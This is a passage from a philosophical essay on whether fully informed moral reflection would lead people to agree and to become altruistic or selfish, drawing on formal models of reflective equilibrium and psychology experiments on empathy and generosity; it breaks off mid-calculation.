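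The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that when moral intuitions seem circular, the best explanation is error, because the great majority of our rankings are not circular. If that is right, many of Ana's circles would disappear when she compared the options more carefully. The holiday circle would remain, because her method of comparison produces it every time she uses it.

### Four ways to deal with a conflict

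Ana could drop one of the intuitions. She might notice that the physical contact is part of what bothers her about the footbridge, and decide that she doesn't want contact to affect her judgement. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, pushing had an average rating of 5.3, dropping someone through a trapdoor 4.5, and flipping the switch 3.7. So contact may explain about half of the difference between pushing and flipping. If Ana discounted contact, she would still have to deal with the other half.

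She could rank the intuitions instead. If her objection to killing always came before her wish to save people, she would leave the switch alone. But then she would have to let the trolley kill a million people rather than divert it towards one, and she might find that harder to accept than the original conflict. She could avoid this by giving each concern a weight, but then she would have to decide how many lives outweigh a killing. Either way, she would have adopted a general principle, though one she reached herself.

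A third possibility is to live with the conflict. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that moral conflicts are more like conflicts between desires than conflicts between beliefs. If Ana believes both that a train leaves at six and that it leaves at seven, she drops one belief when she learns it is false. But if she wants both to go to a wedding and to stay with her sick brother, choosing one doesn't stop her wanting the other. Similarly, she might flip the switch, think she did the right thing, and still feel that she owes something to the family of the person she killed. Williams would not treat that feeling as a mistake.

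Particularists, such as the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, go further and deny that good moral judgement needs general principles. They think the same feature can count in favour of one action and against another. For example, fun is usually a reason to play a game, but if the fun consists in humiliating somebody, it makes the game worse. A particularist could judge the switch and footbridge cases separately, without looking for a rule that covers both.

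Particularism, the view that moral judgement doesn't need general principles, suits someone who has just given up all her moral theories. But order effects are a bigger problem for a particularist than for someone with principles. If Ana judges the switch case differently on Tuesday because she thought about the footbridge case on Monday, she has no principle to check either judgement against. She can only consider the case again, and whatever she was thinking about beforehand may affect that judgement too.

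The fourth option is to look for a theory that fits most of her intuitions and then give up the ones that don't fit. Value reconstruction allows this, as long as she doesn't start from the theory.

### Reflective equilibrium as a calculation

This fourth option is reflective equilibrium. The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the idea in 1955, and John Rawls later named it. Whenever Ana's principles conflict with her judgements about cases, she changes whichever she is more willing to give up.

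Critics have long doubted that this method leads people to agree. Some, including Peter Singer, think it is so conservative that people who start with different views will keep them. Others think the result depends on the order in which someone makes the adjustments. Both claims were hard to test because philosophers had described the method loosely. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) therefore turned it into a model that a computer can run.

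In the model, a person has commitments, which are the sentences they accept, and a theory, which is a set of principles. Both come from a fixed list of sentences, and a fixed set of valid arguments determines which sentences follow from which. These arguments can include background knowledge, so they can represent the facts that Ana and Ben both know. The model then scores each combination of commitments and theory in three ways:

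- Account measures how well the theory matches the commitments. It falls if the theory contradicts a commitment, fails to imply one, or implies something the person has not accepted.
- Systematicity is high when a few principles imply a lot of sentences.
- Faithfulness falls when a person gives up commitments they started with. Adding new ones costs nothing.

The total score is a weighted sum, with weights that add up to 1:

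total = (weight × account) + (weight × systematicity) + (weight × faithfulness).

The computer first finds the theory that gives the highest total with the present commitments. It then finds the commitments that give the highest total with that theory. It repeats the two steps until neither changes anything. A full equilibrium has the highest total of any possible combination of theory and commitments, and its theory implies exactly the person's commitments.

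The process always stops because there are finitely many combinations and no step lowers the total. This follows from how the model is designed, so we can't use the model to learn whether a real person's reflection would settle.

In one of Beisbart and colleagues' examples, a person has five commitments and two rival principles. Each principle implies three of the commitments and contradicts one. The two are equally good, so the computer chooses at random, and the same person can reach either of two outcomes. In the run they describe, the person also gives up a commitment that contradicted nothing. Keeping it would have required a second principle, and with systematicity weighted at 0.55, the loss of systematicity outweighed the benefit of keeping the commitment. Similarly, if Ana cared enough about having a simple theory, she might give up a harmless value, such as her love of card games,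 just because it didn't follow from her main principle.

### The trolley case in the model

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, applies the model to a small set of trolley cases. The person starts with three verdicts:

1. A judge must not frame and execute an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters.
2. A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five.
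3. A bystander must not push a man off a bridge to save five workers.

The person then considers the principle that you must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone. This principle implies the verdicts about the judge and the bridge but contradicts the verdict about the switch.

Freivogel weights account at 0.55, systematicity at 0.35 and faithfulness at 0.10. With these weights, the person adopts the principle and gives up the verdict about the switch. They now think the bystander must let the trolley kill the five.

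A simplified version of the scoring shows why. Let systematicity be 1 divided by the number of principles, and let faithfulness be the share of the original verdicts that the person keeps. If Ana adopts the principle and changes her mind about the switch, her theory fits her commitments perfectly, she has one principle, and she has kept two verdicts out of three:

(0.55 × 1) + (0.35 × 1) + (0.10 × 2/3) = 0.97.

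If she keeps all three verdicts and treats each as its own principle, she gets

(0.55 × 1) + (0.35 × 1/3) + (0.10 × 1) = 0.77.

So she gives up the verdict. But suppose she cares less about simplicity and more about her original intuitions, with weights of 0.46 for account, 0.10 for systematicity and 0.44 for faithfulness. Adopting the principle now scores 0.85 and keeping all three verdicts scores 0.93, so she would still think that the bystander may divert the trolley.

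Between the two calculations, Ana has changed only how much she values a simple theory. She has learned nothing new about trolleys, and the facts don't determine how much she should value one.

### How often people reach the same place

Freivogel then ran the model on 26,000 starting points. A computer generated 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences and their negations, and two random sets of commitments for each. Each pair of starting points has the same arguments but different intuitions, like Ana and Ben after they have learned the facts.

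| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| How many starting points led to a full equilibrium? | 13,621 of 26,000 (52%) |
| How many of those led to only one? | 10,440 of 13,621 (77%) |
| When both members of a pair had exactly one endpoint, how often was it the same? | 648 of 2,444 pairs (27%) |

The second row shows convergence within a person, where the model does fairly well, and the third shows convergence between people, where it does much worse. The 77% may also overstate how consistent real people would be. In the model, a person can reach different endpoints only when two options have the same score and the computer chooses at random. Ana could also reach a different endpoint because she was tired or had just read about a footbridge.

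Freivogel calls two people's commitments compatible if someone could hold both sets without contradiction, so the two people don't have to agree on everything. If Ana has a view about euthanasia and Ben has none, their commitments may still be compatible. Among pairs in which both people reached a full equilibrium, 7% of the starting points were compatible, compared with 31% of the endpoints. But the process sometimes introduced conflicts, as 17% of the endpoints that came from compatible starting points were incompatible.

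In another test, Freivogel took 30 sets of arguments and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical set, 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, but they reached only 22 different endpoints. This is a good answer to critics who say that reflective equilibrium can justify as many views as people start with. But 22 is still a lot of moralities, and they differed in more than details. In every set, each of the seven sentences was part of at least one endpoint, and so was its negation.

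### Does the demand for a simple theory produce the agreement?

Freivogel suggests that systematicity explains why the model increases agreement. If a theory has to be both simple and broad, there are fewer theories to choose from, and so fewer ways to disagree. If that is right, people who refused to systematise their intuitions would lose much of the agreement. Freivogel's appendix gives results for five sets of weights.

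| Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible endpoints | Typical number of different endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 34% | 57% | 16 |
| 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 27% | 31% | 22 |
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 31% | 31% | 32 |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 24% | 30% | 33 |
| 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 15% | 23% | 55 |

In the first row, which has the most weight on systematicity, 34% of pairs reached the same endpoint, compared with only 15% in the last row, which has the least. This seems to support the suggestion, but the last row also has by far the most weight on faithfulness, and people who start with different views will agree less if they hold on to them.

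The first three rows are a better test, because faithfulness is 0.10 in all of them. As systematicity falls from 0.55 to 0.20, the number of different endpoints doubles from 16 to 32. But the share of pairs with the same endpoint hardly changes, and it is slightly higher at 0.20 than at 0.35. This comparison is still imperfect, because the weight on account rises as systematicity falls. So the demand for a simple theory seems to reduce the number of possible endpoints, but it is less clear that it makes two particular people more likely to reach the same one.

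None of these simulations removes theory altogether, but we can work out what would happen in the model if one did. Account and systematicity both depend on a theory, so only faithfulness would be left, and nobody would have a reason to give up any initial commitment. Ana and Ben would keep all their original disagreements. In that sense, the agreement in the model depends on theory, and a strict particularist could not rely on it.

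Ana doesn't have to be a strict particularist. But if she likes simple moral theories and Ben finds them crude, she may give up her verdict about the switch while he keeps his, even if they began with the same reaction to every case.

### What the model leaves out

Real moralities involve far more than seven sentences. Freivogel notes that a serious application of the method can easily involve over a hundred, which gives more than 3<sup>100</sup> possible positions, too many for a computer to search. More sentences also mean more ties, and so probably more endpoints. In *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, Freivogel and Cacean (2024) tested four versions of the model and found that the results depended heavily on the number of sentences and on the weights. They concluded they could not say in general how well any version performs.

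The simulations also used random arguments and starting points. Real people share an evolutionary history and often a culture, so Ana and Ben would probably start much closer together than two random sets of commitments. That could make agreement more likely than it was in the simulations.

The model also leaves out emotions. It weights every commitment equally, so a person in it gives up their horror of torture as easily as their dislike of queue-jumping. Beisbart and colleagues say it would be simple to give some commitments more weight. This would bring the model closer to value reconstruction, but it might also preserve more disagreement, since people would be less willing to give up the commitments they felt most strongly about.

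Finally, the people in the model don't talk to each other, so Ana can't learn that Ben disagrees, ask him why, or begin to doubt her own view as a result.

### Ten people who take one case at a time

In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) built a different model, in which ten people go through cases one by one. Each case is a list of yes-or-no features. Each person has a rule, made up of a central case and a limit on how much another case can differ from it and still be covered.

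In the model, when a person's intuition about a case conflicts with their rule, they can change the central case, change the limit, ignore the intuition, or put the case aside for later. Once they have accepted or rejected a case, they never reconsider it. Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed the model so that each person is certain to reach an equilibrium. They wanted to know how many different equilibria the group would reach.

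Two people can start with the same rule, share an intuition about a new case, and still end up with different rules. For example, Ana and Ben both have a rule centred on the case YYYN, where Y means that a feature is present and N that it is absent. The rule covers any case that differs from YYYN in at most one feature. Both intuitively accept NYYY, which the rule doesn't cover because it differs in two. To cover it, Ana changes the first feature of her central case, making it NYYN, while Ben changes the last feature of his, making it YYYY. Both rules now cover NYYY, but Ben's rule accepts YYYY and Ana's rejects it.

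When the ten people started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. They ended up closer together when they all started with the same rule, but the more intuitions they had, the further apart they ended up, because each conflict gave them another chance to choose differently. Even giving everyone's intuitions a common pattern, so that they accepted a case only if it had a certain feature, brought them closer only when they had few intuitions.

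The group often reached one equilibrium, or only a few, when everyone had the same starting rule and the same number of intuitions, shared the same habits for resolving conflicts, agreed on which features mattered most, and considered the cases in the same order. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think real people are very unlikely to meet all these conditions. The group split more when its members considered the cases in different orders.

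This looks much worse for agreement than Freivogel's results, but the two models represent different kinds of thinker. In Beisbart and colleagues' model, a person can see every sentence at once and take back any earlier commitment, so they can often recover from a bad start. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, a person sees one case at a time and can't go back, so an early choice restricts all later ones. This model also doesn't reward a theory for being simple and covering a lot, so a person only needs a rule that fits the cases.

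The two studies also measure different things. Freivogel asks whether two people reach the same endpoint, while Baumgaertner and Lassiter count the endpoints in a group of ten. Suppose each of nine people independently had a 27% chance of matching Ana. The chance that all nine would match her is

0.27<sup>9</sup> ≈ 0.000008,

or about eight in a million. So a model in which pairs agree fairly often could still produce a group that almost never agrees completely.

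Ana would probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of thinker. Unlike the people Baumgaertner and Lassiter describe, she could go back and change her mind about the switch. But unless the procedure also gave her a much larger memory, she couldn't consider all her intuitions at once, so the order in which she considered them would still have some influence.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that people would agree more if they could tell one another their rules and verdicts. They compare this with courts, where judges try to follow earlier decisions, so each ruling limits later ones. Ana and Ben could likewise go through the cases together and treat each shared verdict as settled. They would be more likely to end up with the same values, but those values might depend on which case they discussed first.

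## Whether the result would be altruistic or selfish

Suppose Ana has learned the facts and settled her conflicting intuitions, and then finds a wallet containing £200 on an empty street. If she returns it because she wants the owner to be all right, her values include some altruism, which means caring about another person's welfare for its own sake. But she might also return it for a reward, or because she suspects somebody is watching. So we can't infer what she values from her behaviour alone.

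There are also many possibilities between caring only about oneself and caring about everyone equally. Ana could love her brother for his own sake and still keep a stranger's money.

### Imagining life without morality

In *What Would You Do Without Morality?* (2008), Yudkowsky asked his readers to suppose someone had proved to them that nothing was right or wrong. He asked whether they would still tip cab drivers, whether they would cheat on their partners, and whether they would still drag an unconscious child off the train tracks.

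Many commenters said they would carry on exactly as before. One had become a vegetarian because causing unnecessary suffering seemed wrong, and remained one after ceasing to think it was wrong in any ordinary sense. Others expected to change. One would care less about abstract good causes but would still react to whatever was happening nearby. Another would be a little more selfish, and a third would stop doing volunteer work. A fourth would start using means they had once thought immoral, and said this had already happened several times in their life. One planned to play video games, join a sports league and earn just enough to pay for prostitutes.

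Some of the disagreement came from the question, which also mentioned a proof that "all utilities equaled zero". Several people took this to mean that they would no longer want anything, so they said they would do nothing. Ana's case is different because she loses her moral theories but keeps her wants.

One commenter distrusted the cheerful answers, writing that people want to believe they are naturally good and that nobody was willing to admit under their real name that they might do something immoral. Another asked those who expected no change whether a ring of invisibility would change them. One person replied that of course it would, just as having billions of dollars would. If so, part of that person's good behaviour depends on other people being able to see it.

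The respondents were also an unusual group, readers of a blog about rationality. Many of them already thought morality was an illusion or a matter of opinion, so the imaginary proof was nothing new to them. All of them were also predicting their own behaviour, which people can get wrong even when they are sincere.

Among the answers he discussed in *The Moral Void* (2008), Yudkowsky noticed that nobody had proposed spending their life spreading their genes as widely as possible. Some people think evolution makes this the real point of morality, but hardly anyone would do it without a moral reason. By contrast, he thought you would probably pull the child off the tracks even if nothing justified it. This is a good way to separate values that depend on a theory from values that don't. But a child on the tracks is about the easiest case, because the child is in plain view and the rescuer can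 help at once. It tells us little about whether the same person would send money to a child they will never meet.

### Two philosophers who gave up morality

Joel Marks had spent most of his career defending Kant's ethics when he became convinced, on Christmas Day 2007, that morality was a myth. In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part I)*, Marks (2010) describes having to learn how to live all over again. He remained a vegetarian, but his explanation was now that he wanted animals not to suffer or die for trivial purposes.

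Marks called his new outlook desirism. In *Beyond the Surf and Spray* he sums it up as acting in accordance with one's considered desires, the desires a person has after examining them in the light of logic, information and experience. This is close to value reconstruction, although Marks had only an ordinary person's knowledge of the facts.

In *An Amoral Manifesto (Part II)*, Marks responds to critics who told him that a person who acts only on desires must be an egoist. He replies that they have confused whose desire it is with what the desire is for. Ana's own desire, for example, could be for her brother to find a job. Someone could even want a neighbour's welfare so much that they gave up their own for it. Marks leaves it to psychologists to find out how egoistic people are. He doubts that they are mainly egoists, but admits that he can't prove it, because people have hidden motives.

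He did not learn about conditions on factory farms until late in life, and he expects that many people would eat less meat if they knew about them. But he accepts that someone could know as much as he does and simply love meat more than animals. Marks (2022), in *Desirism*, describes a sadist kicking a dog. Both the sadist and a more sympathetic person correctly believe that the dog is suffering. This belief makes the sympathetic person try to stop the kicking, but it encourages the sadist to continue.

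By then Marks had begun to wonder whether the whole project had been futile. He described himself as excessively moralistic by temperament, and he reported a friend's criticism that his views might reflect a comfortable, well-educated life without war or poverty. He also recommended that everyone cultivate compassion, but said this was his own preference and went beyond the advice to be rational. So his gentleness after giving up morality may have carried over from before.

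In *Morality*, Garner (2011) recommends a similar change. He thinks that habits, preferences and impulses can do what people usually rely on moral beliefs to do, and do some of it better. People who regard compromise as surrender to evil find it hard to compromise, and people who believe that criminals deserve to suffer may make them suffer when nobody gains from it. He suggests that anyone who gave up such beliefs would find it easier to listen to others and sympathise with them.

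But Garner's *Beyond Morality* proposes an "informed, compassionate amoralism". "Informed" and "amoralism" describe value reconstruction fairly well, and "compassionate" assumes that the result would be altruistic. Someone with little compassion could become an informed amoralist without becoming more compassionate. Marks and Garner were also both philosophy professors who cared enough about ethics to teach it. Someone who cared less about ethics would probably not write an article about losing their belief in morality, so we hear less about how the loss affects such people.

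### When doctrine overrides feeling

Giving up a doctrine could also make people kinder, if the doctrine was what had stopped them from being kind. The Israeli psychologist Georges Tamarin carried out a study in the 1960s that seems to show this happening. He gave 1,066 schoolchildren aged 8 to 14 the biblical story in which Joshua's army destroys Jericho and kills everyone in it, and asked whether Joshua and the Israelites had acted rightly. He gave another 168 children the same kind of story about a General Lin in ancient China. *The Moral Void* reports these results:

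| Commander | Approved | Partly disapproved | Totally disapproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua | 66% | 8% | 26% |
| General Lin | 7% | 18% | 75% |

The figures for Joshua vary between accounts. *A forgotten critic of Israeli society* (2015), an article in Mondoweiss, a news site critical of Israel, draws on Tamarin's 1973 book and gives 60% total approval, 20% total disapproval and 20% in between. In both sets of figures, approval of Joshua was more than 50 percentage points higher than approval of Lin.

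Three quarters of the children who read about Lin condemned him, so most children of that age evidently had feelings against massacre. If religious teaching stopped the children who read about Joshua from applying those feelings to him, correcting their beliefs about God might bring the feelings back. Ana's church may have done something similar to her on a smaller scale.

But the children may instead have excused Joshua because he was on their side. According to Mondoweiss, General Lin was also obeying orders, from his "war-god", so both stories involved a divine command. Loyalty to one's own side may be a feeling rather than a doctrine, and if so, the procedure would keep it. Tooby and Cosmides say in *Groups in Mind* that war is older than the human species and occurs in every part of the world, which at least suggests that such loyalties do not depend on any one religion.

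Tamarin's results differed greatly between schools. At one religious school, 95% of the boys totally approved of Joshua, compared with about a third of the children in two groups from left-wing kibbutzim (communal settlements). Presumably the kibbutz children were also on Israel's side, so teaching seems to have mattered as well as loyalty. But some of the disapproval had nothing to do with mercy. One girl objected to the conquest because she believed that people who enter an impure land become impure.

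### The sensible knave

Hume's "sensible knave", from *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), is the most serious candidate for a fully informed selfish person. The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy. He keeps promises and pays debts because a good reputation is valuable, and he cheats only when he can gain a lot and is very unlikely to get caught.

Suppose the knave finds the wallet. He estimates that there is a 1% chance that someone will trace it to him, which would cost him £5,000. The expected gain from keeping it is

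£200 − (0.01 × £5,000) = £150,

so he keeps it. He has not misjudged anything. If somebody explained to him that the owner would be upset, he would say that he knew.

Ana doesn't have to be a knave to reach the same decision. Suppose she counts her own welfare k times as heavily as a stranger's, and that a pound is worth as much to her as it is to the owner. Then the owner's loss of £200 counts for 200/k in her deliberations, and she keeps the wallet if

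150 > 200/k,

which is true whenever k is greater than about 1.33. With k = 10, the owner's loss counts for only £20. Ana might still return the wallet because she would feel guilty if she didn't. But if her guilt comes from her church's teaching about theft, she may feel less of it once she has given up the teaching.

Hume admitted that he could not easily find an argument that would satisfy the knave. He replied that honest people feel a strong aversion to treachery, and that anyone who feels none has lost a considerable motive to be good. Value reconstruction preserves this sort of motive. If the thought of keeping the wallet disgusts Ana, she has a reason to return it that doesn't depend on any theory. The knave lacks that reason, and learning more facts won't give it to him.

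The knave also needs other people to stay honest. One of Yudkowsky's commenters took much the same position, and would have tried to suppress the proof that there is no morality, because their survival depended on other people continuing to act altruistically. This plan fails if everybody goes through the procedure. Ben would then know every relevant fact, including who took the wallet, so the knave could no longer cheat safely. He would have to behave honestly nearly all the time, though only for his own sake.

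### Sympathy that fades with distance

Most people are not knaves, so a better case for a selfish outcome starts from the sympathy they have. Hume observed in the *Treatise* that we sympathise more with people close to us than with strangers, and more with fellow citizens than with foreigners. Ana, for example, would give up a holiday to look after her brother, but when she feels sorry for a family on the news, she has forgotten them by dinner. She has no false belief about the family that would explain this.

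Hume thought that people correct for distance when they talk about morality, because they could never agree on anything if each person judged only from their own position. Ana does this when she says, sincerely, that a flood abroad is a greater disaster than her brother's redundancy. But saying so doesn't change her feelings much, and she spends the evening on the phone to her brother.

Some writers go further and argue that there is no real altruism. Levy's *The evolution of morality* quotes the biologist Michael Ghiselin: "Scratch an 'altruist' and watch a 'hypocrite' bleed." On this view, an animal helps others only when doing so serves its own interest, and would otherwise be willing to murder its own parents.

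This seems to confuse why a motive evolved with its goal. *The Evolution of Moral Cognition* notes that organisms are not "motivated to spread their genes", although it may look that way. Mothers now love their children because mothers who cared for their children left more descendants. That doesn't mean a mother is secretly thinking about descendants when she gets up at night for her child. Yudkowsky's commenters are a small example, since none wanted to spread their genes but many would still have saved the child.

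So evolution gives us little reason to expect Ana to care only about herself, and much more reason to expect her to care about particular people and give everyone else lower priority.

### Do people help others to relieve their own distress?

A subtler doubt is that Ana might help people only because their pain upsets her. A commenter on *The Moral Void* wrote that his brain would make him feel the pain if he hurt someone, so he avoided hurting people just as he avoided other kinds of pain. When another reader asked whether he would take a pill that let him hurt people without remorse or anguish, he said he wouldn't. Someone else said they would, as long as it had no side effects.

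The pill is a good test of Ana's motive. If all she wants is to stop feeling bad, she should be just as happy to take the pill as to help. If she wants the other person to be well, the pill won't achieve that, because the other person would still be in pain.

The psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues ran a similar test in 1981. They told 44 female students that they were watching a young woman called Elaine receive electric shocks, but the students were actually watching a videotape of her acting. After two rounds, Elaine clearly appeared to be suffering, and the experimenter asked each student whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the students knew that they could leave if they refused, while the others knew that they would have to watch the remaining rounds. The researchers also led half of the students to believe that Elaine shared their values and interests, which they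 expected to produce more empathy.

| How Elaine seemed | Offered help when they could leave | Offered help when they had to keep watching |
|---|---|---|
| Similar to the student | 91% | 82% |
| Different from the student | 18% | 64% |

Students who thought Elaine was different from them mostly behaved as the sceptic would predict. They helped if they would otherwise have to watch her suffer, and left if they could. Students who thought she was like them helped even when they could have left, which would have spared them both the shocks and the sight of her distress.

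Each group had only 11 students, so the difference between 91% and 82% is one person. The experiment also doesn't rule out other selfish motives. A student might have taken the shocks to avoid feeling guilty later about leaving. Batson and his colleagues spent many years testing explanations of this kind, and concluded that empathy makes people want the other person to be better off for that person's own sake.

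The same results give less reason to expect Ana to care about everybody, because real altruism can evidently depend on whether the other person has similar tastes. When the students could leave, about one in five helped Elaine if a few false statements about her tastes, such as which magazines she liked, made her seem different from them. About nine in ten helped if the statements made her seem similar.

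Batson's group later found that empathy can also make people unfair. In a 1995 experiment, participants heard an interview with Sheri, a ten-year-old girl with a fatal illness. She was on a waiting list for treatment that would improve the time she had left, and participants could move her ahead of children who needed it more or had waited longer. Of those asked to imagine how she felt, 73% moved her up, compared with 33% of those asked to stay objective. They gained nothing by moving her, so the choice wasn't selfish, but their compassion left the children she overtook worse off. Ana might do the same for a patient whose name she knew.

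### How much people give to strangers

Economists have a simpler way to measure generosity. In a dictator game, the experimenter gives one person some money and lets them decide how much of it to share with another person, usually an anonymous stranger. The recipient can't reply, refuse or take revenge, so a purely selfish person would keep everything.

Christoph Engel combined more than a hundred papers on these games in *Dictator Games* (2011). On average, people gave away about 28% of the money. That average covers very different kinds of behaviour:

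| Choice | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Gave nothing | 36% |
| Gave exactly half | 17% |
| Gave everything | 5% |
| Gave some other amount | 42% |

About a third of people behaved as the knave would, and nearly two thirds gave something to a person they would never knowingly meet. If the giving reflects stable values, Ana and Ben could easily fall in different rows of this table even though neither has overlooked any fact about the game.

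It is less clear that the giving reflects their values. The participants know that a researcher will see the results, even if nobody can connect an amount with a name. They have also just received free money from somebody who seems to be asking them to share it, and equal sharing is a rule most people learned as children. Some participants may be following the rule without caring about the stranger. Under the procedure, they would set the rule aside, and they might then give less.

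People who keep the money may also be kinder than they seem. A student who keeps £10 instead of giving it to another student may think that neither of them particularly needs it, but might give it to a homeless man outside. An ordinary dictator game measures generosity towards someone whose needs the player doesn't know, whereas Ana would know exactly who was hungry.

### Does thinking make people less generous?

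Value reconstruction involves a lot of reflection. This would push Ana towards the selfish outcome if people are generous by impulse and then talk themselves out of it, or towards the altruistic one if their first impulse is selfish and they have to restrain it.

Researchers have tested this by making people decide quickly, distracting them, tiring them out, or telling them to trust their feelings, and comparing them with people who had time to think. Many of the experiments use a game in which four players can each put money into a shared pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally among the players. If Ana puts in £1, the pot grows by £2 and each player gets 50p, so she loses 50p and the other three gain £1.50 between them. The group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping her own money.

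A 2016 meta-analysis by the psychologist David Rand covered 67 studies with 17,647 participants. When cooperating could not benefit people later, they cooperated 17.3% more if the experiment encouraged them to rely on intuition. When it could benefit them later, intuition made no significant difference. Rand's explanation is that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life, so it becomes a habit, and those who stop to think notice that it won't benefit them this time.

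That would count against the hopeful prediction, since Ana will have plenty of time to notice. But the finding has not held up well. Amanda Kvarven and her colleagues (2020) analysed 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a smaller effect, with no clear effect once they left out six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason. Hanna Fromell, Daniele Nosenzo and Trudy Owens (2020) looked at giving rather than cooperation, in 22 studies with more than 12,000 participants, and found an effect very close to zero.

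The six experiments may show that people who consult their feelings are more generous. That would be encouraging in Ana's case, because under the procedure she keeps her feelings and thinks as well. Or the participants may have guessed that an experimenter who praises emotion wants them to be nice. Either way, none of the studies gave people more than a short time to reflect, so they give no good reason to expect that reflection would make Ana more or less selfish.

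### Do true beliefs widen the circle?

The best-known argument that thinking makes people more altruistic is in Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Singer accepts that human altruism began with care for relatives and for people who could return a favour, but he argues that people who live in groups have to justify their conduct to one another. If Ana takes the largest share of the food, she can't defend it by saying "because I'm Ana", since everyone else could say the same about themselves. She has to give a reason the others could accept, which will treat her interests as no more important than theirs. Once she thinks this way about her own group, she may notice that her group is just one among many. Singer compares reasoning to stepping onto an escalator, because people who start reasoning may end up further along than they meant to go.

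Facts can make Ana somewhat more altruistic. If she believed that people in a distant country did not really grieve for their children, or that fish felt nothing, learning the truth could extend her sympathy to them. Batson's students were much more willing to help a woman they believed to be like themselves, and strangers are often more like us than we suppose, so learning about strangers might make Ana more willing to help them. But she would also learn how they differ from her. If she discovered that a man she had felt sorry for would happily have left her to drown, she might feel less sympathy for him.

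The rest of the journey needs something more than facts. We can set out the argument like this:

1. Her brother's pain matters to Ana.
2. A stranger's pain is just like her brother's.
3. So the stranger's pain should matter to her just as much.

The conclusion follows only if equal pains should matter equally to her, whoever has them. This principle of impartiality is not one of the facts in B*. Without it, Ana can accept the first two statements and reject the third. She cares about her brother partly because he is her brother, and that reason doesn't apply to the stranger.

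Singer could reply that, from the point of view of the universe, Ana's brother is no more important than anyone else. Ana can agree with that too, and ask why she should adopt the universe's point of view when she chooses whom to ring on a Sunday. The demand to justify herself to others doesn't force her to adopt it either, because she could offer them a rule that lets everyone favour their own relatives, and they might be glad to accept it.

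Impartiality could still come from Ana's own intuitions. She may feel that it is unfair to treat like cases differently, as she did when she compared the switch with the footbridge. But Ben may feel this much less strongly. And even if both of them insist on treating like cases alike, Ana could become consistent by caring less about her brother rather than more about strangers. To move towards universal love, she has to care more about being consistent than about keeping her special attachments, and also prefer raising her concern for others to lowering it for the people she already loves.

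### Seeing through the self

Egoism can face a similar problem. One of Yudkowsky's commenters, Pablo Stafforini, told the self-declared egoists that nearly all their reasons for doubting morality were also reasons for doubting that they should look after themselves. For example, if Ana doubts that she should care about Ben because nothing in the universe requires it, she has the same reason to doubt that she should care about her future self.

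Derek Parfit made this question depend on facts as well as logic. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he argued that people are tied to their future selves only by connections such as memories and intentions, which can be stronger or weaker, and not by any deep, further fact. Ana at 80 may have few of the memories and plans she has at 30. If the connections are what matter, Ana at 30 has less reason to treat her older self's interests as uniquely her own, and the difference between her older self and a stranger is smaller.

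Parfit reported that accepting this changed how he felt. His life had once seemed to him like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and when he changed his mind, the walls seemed to disappear. He said he now cared less about the rest of his own life and more about the lives of other people.

If his view is true, it will be among Ana's corrected beliefs, so the procedure itself would tend to make her values more altruistic. But one philosopher's experience is weak evidence, and the belief could instead make Ana less prudent without making her any kinder. She might conclude that her future self is almost a stranger, care as little about it as she does about other strangers, and run up debts for it to pay.

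The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues tested the suggestion in *Death and the Self* (2018). Tibetan Buddhism teaches that there is no lasting self, partly to reduce selfishness and the fear of death. The researchers compared Tibetan monastics with other groups, including lay Tibetans, Hindus and Americans. As expected, the monastics were especially firm in denying that they had a continuing self. But they also reported much more fear of death than any other group. When asked, they were less willing than any other group to give up a slightly longer life so that somebody else could live longer.

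This is a problem for Parfit's suggestion, because the monastics had studied the doctrine for years. But it doesn't show that the doctrine made them more afraid or less generous. Monasteries encourage people to think about death, which may itself be frightening, and people who already fear death may be more likely to enter one. Monastics may also have believed that a longer life would give them more time to prepare for the next one, a belief the procedure would remove if it is false. Or they may have accepted the doctrine about the self without losing their fear, just as Ana still fears the labrador despite what she believes about it. If so, Ana would have to absorb the true belief until it changed how she felt, and it is unclear whether the procedure could guarantee that.

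### Would wealth make people altruistic?

Most evidence so far suggests that people care a lot about themselves and their families, and a little about everyone else. Even a little altruism might be enough if people were rich. *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill's essay on the prospects for moral agreement, considers this argument in the case where advanced AI makes people millions of times richer.

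The argument for an altruistic result is that selfish wants are satisfied sooner than altruistic ones. Ana values her first warm coat a great deal but would get almost nothing from a tenth. If she pays for sight-saving operations, though, the thousandth child gains as much as the first. Once she has bought the things she most wants for herself, the next pound does more good, by her own standards, if she gives it away.

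Suppose that when Ana has already spent c pounds on herself, another pound on herself is worth 1,000,000/c to her, and that a pound given to strangers is always worth 1. The two are equal when

1,000,000/c = 1, so c = £1,000,000.

Below £1 million, she spends everything on herself. With £2 million, she gives away half. With £1 billion, she gives away 99.9%, although she is no kinder than she was when she had £500,000 and gave nothing. A knave, who gets nothing from other people's welfare, would give nothing however rich he was.

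Moorhouse and MacAskill think this argument has some force but doubt it shows that most resources would go to altruistic ends. Some selfish wants may never run out. A person could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want ever more blissful copies of themselves, or want to keep collecting galaxies. Other people want to have more than a rival, which no amount of wealth can satisfy if the rival is getting richer too. If Ana valued each pound spent on monuments to herself at 2, however many she had already built, she would never start giving money away. Some wants are also neither selfish nor altruistic, such as a wish to fill the universe with shrines to a particular faith.

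They also look at what rich people do now. Billionaires own about $16 trillion between them. If this earned 5% a year after inflation, their income from it would be

0.05 × $16 trillion = $800 billion.

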